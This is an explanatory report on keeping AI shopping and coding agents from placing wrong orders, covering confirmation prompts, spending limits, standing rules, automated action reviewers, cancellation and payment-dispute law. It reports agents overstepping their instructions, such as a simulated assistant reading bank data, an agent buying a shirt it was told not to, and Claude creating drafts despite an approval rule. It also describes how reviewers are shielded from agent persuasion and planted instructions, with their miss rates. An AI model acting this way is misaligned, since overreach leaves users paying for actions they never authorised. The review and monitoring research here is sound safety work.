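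*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that re-entry added 6.6 seconds per session in Adelman's trial. The paper's own project tried a similar prompt in one emergency department and recorded 35% fewer near misses over eight weeks. The prompt added 6.2 seconds at first, but only 4.0 for clinicians who knew the system well. Staff said they often realized they had the wrong patient before they typed anything. Perhaps knowing they would have to type made them look at the screen more carefully than a button would have.

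A forced delay can work too. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) describes a prompt that clinicians in five emergency departments couldn't dismiss for 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 according to NEJM Journal Watch. After two years, the rate was still 24.8% lower than before the prompt. The study wasn't a randomized trial, but it is good evidence that a frequent prompt can remain useful despite habituation.

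However, the delay took up 1.5 hours of physicians' time for each error it prevented, because so many prompts appeared when nothing was wrong. At the office manager's $30 an hour, that would be $45 per error, which is slightly more than a $40 loss but far less than a $2,160 one.

In a purchase, the user should have to enter the quantity from memory. If the prompt reads "Type 100 to confirm", she can copy the number without thinking. If it asks "How many boxes do you need?" above an empty field, before showing the order, she will probably type 10, and the software can stop the order for 100. This would catch both her own typing error and the agent's misreading, whereas a side-by-side display catches only the misreading. The hospital trials are closer to the case where she made the error herself, since the clinicians were checking their own choice of patient, not a machine's.

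Some information helps prevent errors without adding a step for the user. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 2.5 million emergency department orders. There were 133 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 when the record displayed the patient's photograph and 186 when it didn't. The hospital didn't choose at random which patients to photograph, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as how ill the patients were.

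*Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* (Horng, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) linked a visual aid to 49% fewer duplicate laboratory orders but found no significant change for medications. A shopping agent could similarly keep the quantity and total on the screen in large type while it works, so the manager might notice the 100 before any prompt appears.

### Checking who will receive the money

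Banks use another kind of confirmation to stop people from paying the wrong account. In the UK, a service called Confirmation of Payee checks the recipient's name against the account details when someone starts a transfer (Payment Systems Regulator, *Compliance report on Specific Direction 17*, 2025). The sender sees a warning if the names don't match.

The service seems to prevent many mistakes. Finextra's *Confirmation of Payee five years on* reports that claims to recover money sent to the wrong account have fallen by 59% as a share of payments since the launch. The figure comes from a member of the team that built the service, and other changes over the same years may have contributed to the fall. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) also found fewer accidentally misdirected payments, but was more tentative about scams, citing "some evidence"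 of an effect. Money Expert's *Make Confirmation of Payee More Available to Tackle Fraud, Payments Regulator Says* (2021) reports the regulator's warning that fraudsters try to persuade people to ignore mismatches.

Name checks work best when the sender already knows the right name. *On the security and privacy of Interac e-Transfers* (2019) describes a Canadian service that, for some recipients, shows the sender the legal name registered to an email address. A sender who has guessed the address and isn't sure of the recipient's full name may see a plausible name and wrongly conclude the guess was right.

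The right name also doesn't prove that the money arrived. In *The Role of User-Agent Interactions on Mobile Money Practices* (2023), a study of Kenya and Tanzania, some people who sent money through a human agent relied on hearing the agent read out the recipient's name. Others also phoned the recipient, because the right name sometimes appeared before the money had arrived.

In the paper order, the name "Harbor Office Supply" is a weak check by itself because it sounds like a shop that sells paper. The manager learns more from the note that the office has never bought from this seller. When an agent sends a file, the recipient's full address and a note such as "outside your company" would be more useful than the recipient's first name.

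### When extra effort is worth it

If typing a quantity takes the manager 6.6 seconds, as re-entry did in Adelman's trial, it costs about $0.06 at $30 an hour. If 2% of orders are wrong and each wrong order costs $40, typing is worth the cost if it raises the share of wrong orders she catches by about 7 percentage points. If a wrong order costs $2,160, an increase of a fraction of a point is enough. If it costs $5, the increase would have to be about 55 points, which is too much to expect.

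More seriously, the extra work can make users less attentive to later prompts. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reviews studies in which clinicians described "clicking fatigue" from the number of steps in ordering software, and in which slow systems led to inattentive clicking. A box labelled "I have reviewed this order" is likely to have the same effect on shoppers, because the correct response is always the same.

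Friction can also drive people to riskier methods. US safety guidance used to recommend that hospital software let clinicians open only one patient's record at a time. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) explains why the latest version drops this advice. A randomized trial and several other studies found that the limit didn't reduce wrong-patient orders, and clinicians got around it by borrowing colleagues' logins or giving orders verbally. Similarly, an office manager who has to type a number to confirm every box of staples an AI agent orders may switch the confirmations off.

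Asking the user to type an answer therefore makes sense when a purchase is expensive, hard to cancel or unusual for the user, as long as the answer isn't already on the screen. One tap is enough when the manager's agent orders the usual 10 boxes from the usual shop. But if it is about to spend $2,612 at a shop she has never used, typing the number of boxes she needs is worth the seven seconds it takes.

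## Fewer prompts through standing rules and automated review

An agent that asks about every order uses up attention that the user needs for the few orders that matter. To reduce the number of prompts, the user can approve a plan before the agent starts, limit what it may spend and where, or set standing rules for types of action. An automated reviewer can also check each action and pass only some to the user.

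Here is how each might treat the order for paper:

| Substitute | Example setting | The agent turns 10 into 100 | The user types 100 by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | A plan with the product, quantity and shop | Software can stop the order because it departs from the plan | The plan also has 100, so the user has to notice |
| Spending limit | $300 per order | The limit stops the order | The limit stops the order |
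| Standing rule | "Ask before spending money" | The user gets a prompt | The user gets a prompt |
| Automated reviewer | Default rules against dangerous commands | The order probably goes through | The order probably goes through |

### Approving a plan

Anthropic added plan approval to Claude in Chrome, its browser agent, in November 2025. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the user approves a plan once, and the agent then carries out the whole task within the plan's bounds. The plan lists the websites the agent will use and its approach, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. The agent needs new permission to visit any other site, and it still asks before downloading a file or entering sensitive information.

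A plan gives the user one decision, in ordinary language, while the request is still fresh in their mind. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands. If the agent has misread the quantity, the plan may show the wrong number, such as 100 boxes, before the agent has contacted any shop.

If the misreading happens later, the plan helps only when software enforces the right details. A plan that lists only approved websites would let the agent buy 100 boxes from any of them. To stop the order, the plan has to include the quantity and a maximum price, and a separate program has to compare them with the merchant's checkout. Some facts, such as the final shipping charge, may not be known when the user approves the plan.

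Anthropic's newer side panel for Chrome no longer uses the plan. It uses automated review by default, and users who prefer manual approval get a prompt before each action. As of August 2026, the guide also prohibited purchases in every mode, so the office couldn't have used this product to buy its paper.

### Limits on amounts and merchants

A spending limit can catch a wrong order without any information about what the user meant. With tax and shipping, the paper costs about $26 a box, so a limit of $300 per order allows 11 boxes and stops an order for 100. The limit works whether the agent misread the number or the manager mistyped it.

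However, the limit has to be close to the normal price. An office that sets it at $3,000 so that the agent can buy laptops would also allow an order for 114 boxes of paper. Separate limits for paper and computers would solve this. A limit per order doesn't stop an agent from placing the same correct order ten times, so the office needs a monthly limit too.

Claude in Chrome lets a company's administrators restrict the agent to approved sites or block particular ones, regardless of what the user has allowed. A similar list of approved merchants would stop an order from Harbor Office Supply, where the office has never shopped, but not an order for 100 boxes from its regular supplier.

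Limits can also make the remaining prompts more useful. Suppose an agent places 1,000 orders, 20 of them wrong, and a limit sends 15 of the wrong orders and 30 correct ones to the user. A third of the prompts then involve an error, compared with 2% if the user is asked about every order. Under the earlier asking rule, with a $40 loss and a catch rate of 13.6%, each prompt is worth $1.81 instead of $0.11. The other five wrong orders go through without a prompt, which is acceptable only if the losses from them are small.

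### A test of standing rules

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan tested whether standing rules offer both fewer prompts and firmer control. The rules gave weaker protection than asking the user about everything.

The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed to do what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with budgeting.

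One group approved or refused every action. A second group set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five of the 18 actions fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically. For the third group, a model had sorted the actions beforehand, sending ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach, and letting the rest through. Because the model blocked none itself, this group's results depended on how people answered those ten prompts.

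| | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approved $12 travel insurance when asked | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Approved a $25 airport lounge pass when asked | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |

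After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated review group, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Standing rules didn't reliably save time compared with approving every action, though users would set them only once and could save more time over many days.

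Most of the rules that participants set still required the assistant to ask. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The assistant carried out 148 overreach actions in this group. A person had approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule.

"Ask" is an understandable choice for spending, since "never" would have blocked the airport ride and "allow" would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass. It was less useful for private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything legitimate. Still, 23 of 35 people, who couldn't have known what the assistant would try to do, chose "ask".

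### Why people approved more after setting rules

People with standing rules approved more overreach when they were prompted, which is harder to explain. Selection could account for part of the difference, because anyone who set "never" for spending got no prompt about the lounge pass, so the people most likely to refuse it weren't counted. But selection can't explain the whole gap. Even if everyone who got no prompt would have refused, the approval rate for the lounge pass would have been 19 in 35, or 54%, still well above the other two groups. Across all seven actions it would also have been 54%, compared with 40% for people who were asked to approve every action and 46% for the automated review group.

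Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, so they took a prompt as a sign that the system was working as planned. The study can't confirm this. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling wouldn't have helped them notice that the rules were weaker.

Some of the approvals may also have been reasonable. Yan defined overreach by what the task required, and a traveler can reasonably decide on the spot to buy $12 of insurance even if the task doesn't require it. But participants also approved actions similar to ones they had rejected in questions before the simulation. Those with standing rules did so in 24 of the 56 cases where they had answered "never" and later got a prompt anyway.

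Recruitment was the study's main weakness. Yan found participants through UserTesting, a paid testing service, over two days in August 2026. All were US residents and received $10 for about 11 minutes of work. The software first assigned people to the three groups at random, but Yan later recruited more people for the standing rules group alone. Only 16 of the 35 people in that group came from the random stage. When only those 16 are counted, the gap between the standing rules group and the group that approved every action was 25.0 points, so the extra recruits didn't create the result. The smaller group does make that estimate less precise. Nobody had real money or data at stake, and one short day can't show how people would revise their rules after a bad purchase.

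The four categories were also very broad. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as one for a particular recipient or amount, which the software could propose after the user has made several similar decisions. For the office, a good rule would be "allow up to 12 boxes of paper per order from our usual supplier, and ask about anything else". This rule would let the routine order through and stop the order for 100.

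Any such rule also depends on software recognizing which actions it covers. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category, the program that sorts tools by their descriptions failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11%, but the program then interrupted 7% of the harmless tools.

### Predicting what the user would choose

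If people won't write detailed rules, software could try to learn them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, surveyed about 200 people in the US on whether an imaginary assistant should share particular data with particular tools, such as their Social Security number with a tax program. The researchers then trained a system to predict each person's answers from their earlier decisions and those of similar people.

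The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, but a program that always answered "allow" would have scored 69%, because people had allowed that share of the requests in the test. The system wrongly allowed 15.2% of the requests that people would have denied, while the always-allow program would have allowed all of them. The test left out the answers in which people wanted the assistant to ask again next time, which may be the hardest to predict.

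Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system answered only if it was confident, but it was confident about only 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to decide the rest. With no record of a person's decisions, the system was right 66.9% of the time. Adding their decisions on one to four of the assistant's tasks raised this by 10.8 points.

Wu and colleagues studied data sharing, not purchases. Their system predicts whether a person would allow a type of request, not whether the agent has carried it out correctly. If it were used for purchases, an office manager who always approves paper orders would train it to approve them, perhaps including the order for 100 boxes. It would also learn from any approvals she gave without reading the requests.

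### How Claude Code's automated reviewer decides

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's agent can read files and edit the user's project without review. Most other actions, such as running commands and contacting outside services, go to an automated reviewer unless the user has set a narrow rule allowing them.

The reviewer is a language model separate from the agent. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. It also doesn't see the contents of web pages or files the agent has read, because an attacker might have hidden instructions in them. A quick first check flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower second check reconsiders those flags.

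Anthropic sorts the reviewer's rules by how firm they are. The reviewer blocks a few actions, such as leaking confidential data, even if the user requests them. It blocks many other risky actions unless an exception applies or the user has specifically asked for that exact action. A request to "clean up" a project, for example, doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. A user can set an "ask" rule, which takes effect before the reviewer runs and always produces a prompt.

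When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, it stops.

Anthropic has published several error rates for the reviewer:

| Published | What Anthropic tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
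| Early 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond what employees wanted | Missed 17% |
| Early 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
| August 2026 | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | Missed 12% before improvements and 7% after |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to overreach, but it represents only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The later figures come from different tests, so they don't show how much the reviewer has improved on real overreach. The 12% and the later 7% are directly comparable, although Apollo had shared some of the attacks used with Anthropic before the improvements.

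OpenAI has a similar reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Codex could take 9,280 of them within its *sandbox*, a restricted area where it doesn't need permission. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the denied cases and asked the user in the other three.

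The user therefore got three prompts instead of 720, but would not have seen any mistakes among the 713 approvals. In a separate test, the reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial examples of overreach.

### Why a wrong quantity can get through

Claude Code's default rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing safeguards or interfering with other people's work. None of them concerns prices or quantities, and an order for 100 boxes of paper doesn't look dangerous even if the quantity is wrong. A reviewer that blocks 89% of dangerous commands could therefore miss most wrong quantities, and Anthropic hasn't published a test of how many it catches.

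However, one of the reviewer's principles could help, which is to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user agrees. In Anthropic's example, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The reviewer is designed to block this because the user might have meant another job. An agent that turns 10 boxes into 100 has also supplied a detail the user never gave.

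To notice this, the reviewer needs to see both numbers, as it would if the user writes 10 and the agent's request to the shop contains 100. But if an old cart already holds 100 boxes and the agent's final request contains only the cart's reference number, the 100 appears only in the shop's reply, which Claude Code's reviewer doesn't read. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's reviewer does see relevant replies from tools, so it could find the 100 there, but it is also more exposed to instructions that an attacker has planted in them. It also mainly targets data leaks, stolen credentials, weakened security and destructive actions.

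A reviewer for purchases should therefore have its own rules. It could take the quantity, price and seller from the merchant's checkout and compare them with the user's instruction. Ordinary software can do this when the instruction contains a number. Giving the reviewer only those fields would also make it hard for hidden instructions to reach it. To catch an order that the manager mistyped, the reviewer would also need a spending limit or her past orders.

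### What has changed since the 2026 surveys

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposals for letting users control agents and tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. No proposal fully achieved all three qualities the review looked for: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and predictable enforcement. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, as an office would need to do when it switches suppliers.

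The commercial agents usually let users change their minds, but they tended either to prompt users very often or to rely on a model whose decisions users could barely see or control. Standing rules can also fail. Michael and Roesner set Claude's chatbot to "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, and it created a draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unwanted draft is harmless, but the same failure with a rule about purchases could be expensive.

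The finding that Claude asks the user by default is now out of date. Anthropic said in an update dated October 22, 2026, that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Automated review has therefore spread from a tool for programmers to products for the general public.

Two claims in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) are also out of date. Using data from April 2026, the paper reported that no deployed system trusted a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe, and that none of 21 products checked each action against the user's original request. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* had already introduced automated review as an optional preview, and OpenAI released its reviewer in late April. In both products, a model considers what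 the user asked for and approves most of the actions it reviews without asking a person. The paper is still right that companies keep people involved, since both products have fixed permission rules and stop the agent after repeated denials.

### Whether an automated reviewer gives the user an opportunity

Suppose the office manager types 100 by mistake and an automated reviewer lets the order through. Under section 10(2) of UETA, she can undo the error only if the merchant's electronic agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The merchant might argue that the automated review was such an opportunity.

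This argument is probably wrong. The drafters' example of an opportunity is a confirmation screen shown to the individual, and the manager saw nothing. The reviewer had a chance to stop the order, but the manager did not. Also, in most purchases the reviewer belongs to the company that provides the agent, while the section concerns what the merchant's system provided.

A merchant that runs its own reviewer has a better case, especially in Michigan, where the statute's only test is whether the system provided for preventing or correcting the error. A shop that automatically checks for unusual quantities could argue that it provided for prevention. The manager could reply that the shop did not provide for preventing this error, since the order went through. Courts don't seem to have addressed the point.

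If the reviewer passes the order to the manager, the prompt can give her an opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake, provided that it shows the quantity and lets her change it. An approved plan that listed 100 boxes also comes close to giving her that opportunity, at least where the seller also runs the agent. A spending limit or an "allow" rule is different because she set it before the mistake happened. UETA doesn't let the parties change her right to withdraw by agreement, though a merchant might argue that she accepted the risk of any order within her limit.

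The merchant's argument is weaker under EU and UK law, which requires the means of correction to help customers identify their errors. A reviewer that silently approves an order doesn't do this.

A merchant that wants to rule out withdrawal under UETA should therefore still show a person the order before accepting it.

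## Correcting an order after it has been placed

If the office manager, her agent and any automated reviewer all miss the mistake, the shop receives an order for 100 boxes of paper. She may still get most or all of the money back, but fixing the mistake becomes slower and more expensive once the paper ships, and more so once it is delivered.

### Five ways to reverse an action

The easiest method is to delay the action. Gmail holds each message for 5 to 30 seconds, depending on the user's settings, and the user can stop it from being sent by clicking "Undo Send". An agent provider could hold orders and messages like this without any help from the merchant or the recipient. But the user has to learn of the held action in time, so 30 seconds is of little use if the agent works while she is in a meeting. During a longer delay, the price may rise or the last seat may sell.

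A cancellation window gives the buyer a fixed time to cancel an order the merchant has accepted, such as the 24 hours Amazon allows after an automatic purchase. The merchant has to hold back the shipment during this time, and the user has to be notified of the deadline. The cancel button should send the request straight to the merchant's system, since an agent that misread the order could also misread a request to cancel it.

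Undo restores an earlier state. Software can do this if it kept a copy, as a trash folder does, or if it can exactly reverse the action, for example by removing a calendar entry that the agent just added. A coding agent that deletes a file with a shell command usually bypasses the trash folder, so the developer needs a backup made before the agent started.

A return adds a second transaction that offsets the original one. The merchant has to accept the goods, under its own policy or by law, and someone has to pay for shipping them back.

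Finally, a buyer who paid by card can ask the card issuer to reverse the charge (a *chargeback*). The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, advises buyers to ask the seller first in *How can I get a refund on a product or service*. A dispute takes longer than a return, and the buyer needs a reason that the issuer recognizes.

| Action | Free to reverse | Reversible at a cost | Not reversible |
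|---|---|---|---|
| Buying paper | Before the shop ships it | After shipping, for the price of the return | Once the office has used the paper |
| Buying a nonrefundable plane ticket | During any free cancellation period | Later, if the airline offers partial credit | If the airline offers nothing, or the plane has left |
| Sending a message | While the software is holding it | After sending, a correction may limit the harm | Once the recipient has read it |
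| Making a bank transfer | Before the bank carries it out | If the recipient agrees to return the money, less any fees | If the recipient keeps it and nobody can recover it |

Airline tickets sold as nonrefundable are often refundable for a short time after booking. US rules have long required airlines to hold a fare or allow free cancellation for 24 hours when a passenger books at least a week before departure. The rule doesn't bind online travel agencies, so a user may be unable to fix an AI agent's mistake if the agent booked through one.

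Bank transfers leave much less time. An instant transfer in euros reaches the recipient within ten seconds. If the payer gave the wrong account number, EU law requires the payer's bank to make reasonable efforts to recover the money, but not to refund it. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, developed a protocol called x402 that lets agents pay instantly in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons, x402 gives buyers no right to a reversal or chargeback.

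### Whether undo works better than asking first

Interface designers often recommend undo over a warning because undo doesn't slow down people whose action was correct. No published experiment seems to have compared the two for purchases by AI agents, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

People notice some errors soon after placing an order. The wrong-patient orders in Adelman and colleagues' hospital trial were ones clinicians had quickly cancelled themselves, though the trial can't show what share of errors they noticed. The Citigroup trader noticed the mistake only after clicking through the pop-ups, too late to avoid a large loss.

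The earlier arithmetic gives a rough idea of when undo is enough. Let u be the share of wrong orders that the user notices while cancellation is still free. The expected loss with undo alone is p × (1 − u) × L, compared with c + p × (1 − d) × L for asking first. Undo is cheaper when

u > d − c / (p × L)

Assuming, as before, that 2% of orders are wrong, answering a prompt costs $0.25, and users catch 80% of errors when asked, undo is better than a prompt for $40 mistakes if users notice more than about 49% of them in time. For $2,160 mistakes, they would have to notice more than 79%. This assumes that users spend no time on notices about correct orders. If they read each notice as carefully as a prompt, undo saves no time.

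An agent can also ask for confirmation before ordering and allow cancellation afterward. If users catch 13.6% of errors at the prompt and half of the rest during the cancellation window, the expected cost of a possible $2,160 mistake is about $19 per order, compared with about $38 for confirmation alone and $22 for cancellation alone. The real benefit could be smaller, because someone who has just approved 100 boxes may be less likely to check the order again.

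### The EU's 14-day right

Consumers in the EU have a much simpler remedy than the input-error laws provide. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, a person who buys goods online can withdraw from the contract up to 14 days after delivery, without giving a reason. This right applies whether the consumer mistyped the order or the agent misread it, even if the shop showed a perfect confirmation screen.

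To withdraw from the purchase, the consumer has to tell the merchant and then send the goods back within 14 days. The merchant refunds the price and the standard delivery charge, but may wait until it has the goods or proof that the consumer sent them. The consumer normally pays for the return. If the merchant never told the consumer about the right to withdraw, the consumer has up to 12 more months to use it.

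Since June 19, 2026, merchants that sell through an online interface have also had to provide a withdrawal function, labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear. The function must be easy to find and available for the whole withdrawal period. The consumer identifies the contract and presses a second button to confirm. The merchant then sends an acknowledgment with the date and time.

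This helps less if the consumer's agent placed the order and the consumer has never seen the shop's website, so the agent's order summary should link to the function and give the deadline. The agent could presumably fill in the form too, but the consumer should check that the acknowledgment arrives.

The exceptions cover many of the things people ask agents to book. The 14-day right doesn't apply to plane or train tickets, or to hotel stays, car rentals or concert tickets for specific dates. Custom-made and perishable goods are also exempt, as are software and hygiene products once unsealed. Consumers lose the right for a download once it begins, if they agreed to that beforehand.

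The right also belongs only to consumers, so an office can't use it to return paper. US federal law has no general equivalent for online purchases, so most American shoppers have to rely on the shop's own policy.

### The order for paper, from two minutes to an opened box

Suppose the shop allows free cancellation until 5 p.m. and after that accepts returns at the buyer's expense. The table compares the office, which is in the US, with an EU consumer who made the same purchase. The UETA entries assume that the manager typed 100 herself and that the shop gave her no chance to correct it.

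| Noticed | Practical remedy | Legal right of the US office | Legal right of an EU consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 minutes | Cancel for free | Cancellation under the shop's terms; perhaps withdrawal under UETA | Withdrawal, even before delivery |
| After dispatch | Ask the shop to recall the parcel, or arrange a return | The shop's returns policy; perhaps UETA | Withdrawal, by telling the shop |
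| After delivery | Return all 100 boxes, or agree with the shop to return 90 | The same, with prompt notice under UETA | Withdrawal within 14 days of delivery |
| After opening a box | Ask the shop to take back the sealed boxes | The returns policy; the UETA right is in danger | Withdrawal, with a possible deduction for the opened box |

After two minutes, the shop may only have reserved the $2,612 on the card, in which case cancelling releases the money. The manager shouldn't rely on UETA and let the 5 p.m. deadline pass, because the merchant could argue that its cancel button gave her an opportunity to correct the error.

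Once the paper has shipped, she should contact the shop before it arrives and include the notice that UETA requires. An EU consumer has to send a clear statement too, because simply refusing the parcel doesn't count as withdrawing.

After delivery, the obvious solution is for the buyer to keep 10 boxes and return the other 90 for a refund of $2,160, less freight. UETA doesn't give her the right to do that, so she should get the shop's agreement in writing before anyone opens a box.

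Opening a box is riskier for the manager than for the EU consumer, because she can lose her UETA right if she uses any of the paper. The EU consumer may open a box to inspect the paper as they would in a shop, and printing on it only reduces their refund. If the agent caused the mistake, the UETA right probably never applied, so the manager loses little under that law by opening a box, but the shop may be less willing to take the box back.

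### Unauthorized payments and mistaken ones

If the shop refuses a refund, the manager may ask her bank for help. Payment law protects people well against *unauthorized* payments, such as a thief's purchase with a stolen card. It protects them much less when they allowed an agent to make a payment but the agent bought the wrong thing.

Regulation E contains the main US rules for debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law presumes that a transfer is authorized if the consumer gave an agent the credentials, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. FBT Gibbons gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. Telling the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments would prevent later mistakes but wouldn't get the consumer a refund for the filter.

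Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, gives consumers more room to dispute a charge. A payment is authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But a consumer can also dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, generally within 60 days of the statement. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) also reports that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase.

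A consumer who received 100 boxes would have a difficult case even if they had paid by credit card. The shop delivered what the agent ordered, so it would be hard to claim that the goods were "not delivered as agreed". A consumer who refused the delivery could at least argue that they never accepted the goods. The office is in a weaker position because these dispute rights mostly exclude business purchases, so it depends on the card network's rules and the issuer's goodwill.

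The manager also should not report the purchase as fraud when her own agent made it. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) explains that the cardholder's claim determines the dispute's category. A complaint about a wrong quantity counts as a consumer dispute, which the merchant loses unless it can show that the order matched the listing and the user's authorization. Chargeflow sells dispute services to merchants, so it has a reason to stress their risks, but Goodwin also expects merchants to bear most of these losses.

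EU law also distinguishes between authorized and unauthorized payments. A bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day if the customer reports it promptly and within 13 months. If the customer consented in the way agreed with the bank, the payment is authorized, however bad the purchase was. There is an exception for payments initiated by or through the seller. If the customer didn't approve an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected, they can ask for a refund within eight weeks.

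That exception might help someone who gave an agent general permission to buy paper and then saw a charge of $2,612, but not someone who approved that total. Visa reports that, in its European program for agent payments, a *passkey* (a login secured by the user's device) linked every transaction to a verified user and an explicit instruction. Such a link protects users against thieves but makes it harder to call a mistaken payment unauthorized. In the UK, the consumer group Which? says it is unclear whether chargeback and Section 75, a law that makes credit card companies share liability with sellers, cover purchases made inside an AI platform.

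### What a payment mandate can prove

In many of these disputes, the important question is what the user authorized. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is designed partly to record this. The record consists mainly of *mandates*, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay.

As AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes it, a purchase with the user present works like this:

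1. The merchant sends the agent a signed checkout with the items and prices.
2. The agent prepares a Checkout Mandate, which covers what it may buy, and a Payment Mandate, which covers the payment.
3. The user reviews and signs both on a "trusted surface", a screen run by conventional software instead of a language model.
4. The company that holds the payment details checks the Payment Mandate before releasing them, and the merchant checks the Checkout Mandate against its own checkout.
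5. The merchant and its payment processor each return a signed receipt.

Both mandates contain a *hash* of the checkout, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone later changed the quantity from 100 to 10, the hash would no longer match the checkout.

A user who won't be present signs "open" mandates that set limits in advance. According to the payments company Eco, the payment limits can include a budget, an amount range, approved payees, dates and a maximum number of repeat purchases. The agent later signs the final mandates with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies must check them against the limits.

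Suppose the manager's open mandate allows at most 10 boxes and the agent submits a checkout for 100. The merchant has to reject the order, and if it doesn't, the record is strong evidence against the merchant. If the mandate's only limit is a $3,000 budget, the same order passes every check, and the record helps the merchant.

When the manager is present, the mandates can prove that the shop offered 100 boxes for $2,612, that someone used her credential to approve them, and that nobody changed the details later. They can't prove that she read the number or wanted 100 boxes. They may not even show that she originally typed 10, because the agent creates the mandates after interpreting her request, and AP2 doesn't specify how it should interpret it. If the agent misreads her request and she signs without noticing, the mandates will still be valid even though they record the wrong order.

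Keeping the original instruction with the mandate would help with this problem. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer, the payment service and the agent provider can all have accurate records, but the retailer sees only a valid permission to check out, because the instruction not to buy stays with the provider. Luitel wants the provider to keep the request, convert it into limits that other companies can enforce, and have the user approve those limits before the agent starts.

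A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct the federal standards agency, NIST, to identify or develop ways to verify an agent's authority. Luitel points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require records that connect all the companies involved in a purchase.

Some mistakes remain even when every limit is accurate. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a flight within the user's specifications but leaves the user one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch the next plane. The mandate would show that the agent followed its instructions, even though the ticket is practically useless.

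AP2 also does not specify how long companies must keep these records, how a bank obtains them, or how to use them to decide a dispute. So the person deciding the manager's claim might never see a mandate that supports it.

### What card companies and agent providers promise

American Express has made the clearest promise about mistakes by AI agents. It announced the protection on April 14, 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the company describes it as a future benefit and promises full terms later. The published outline sets these conditions:

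- The customer has an eligible US credit card issued by American Express.
- The agent is registered with American Express and uses its developer kit.
- The agent sent American Express a purchase intent that the customer had authenticated.
- The purchase differs from that intent.
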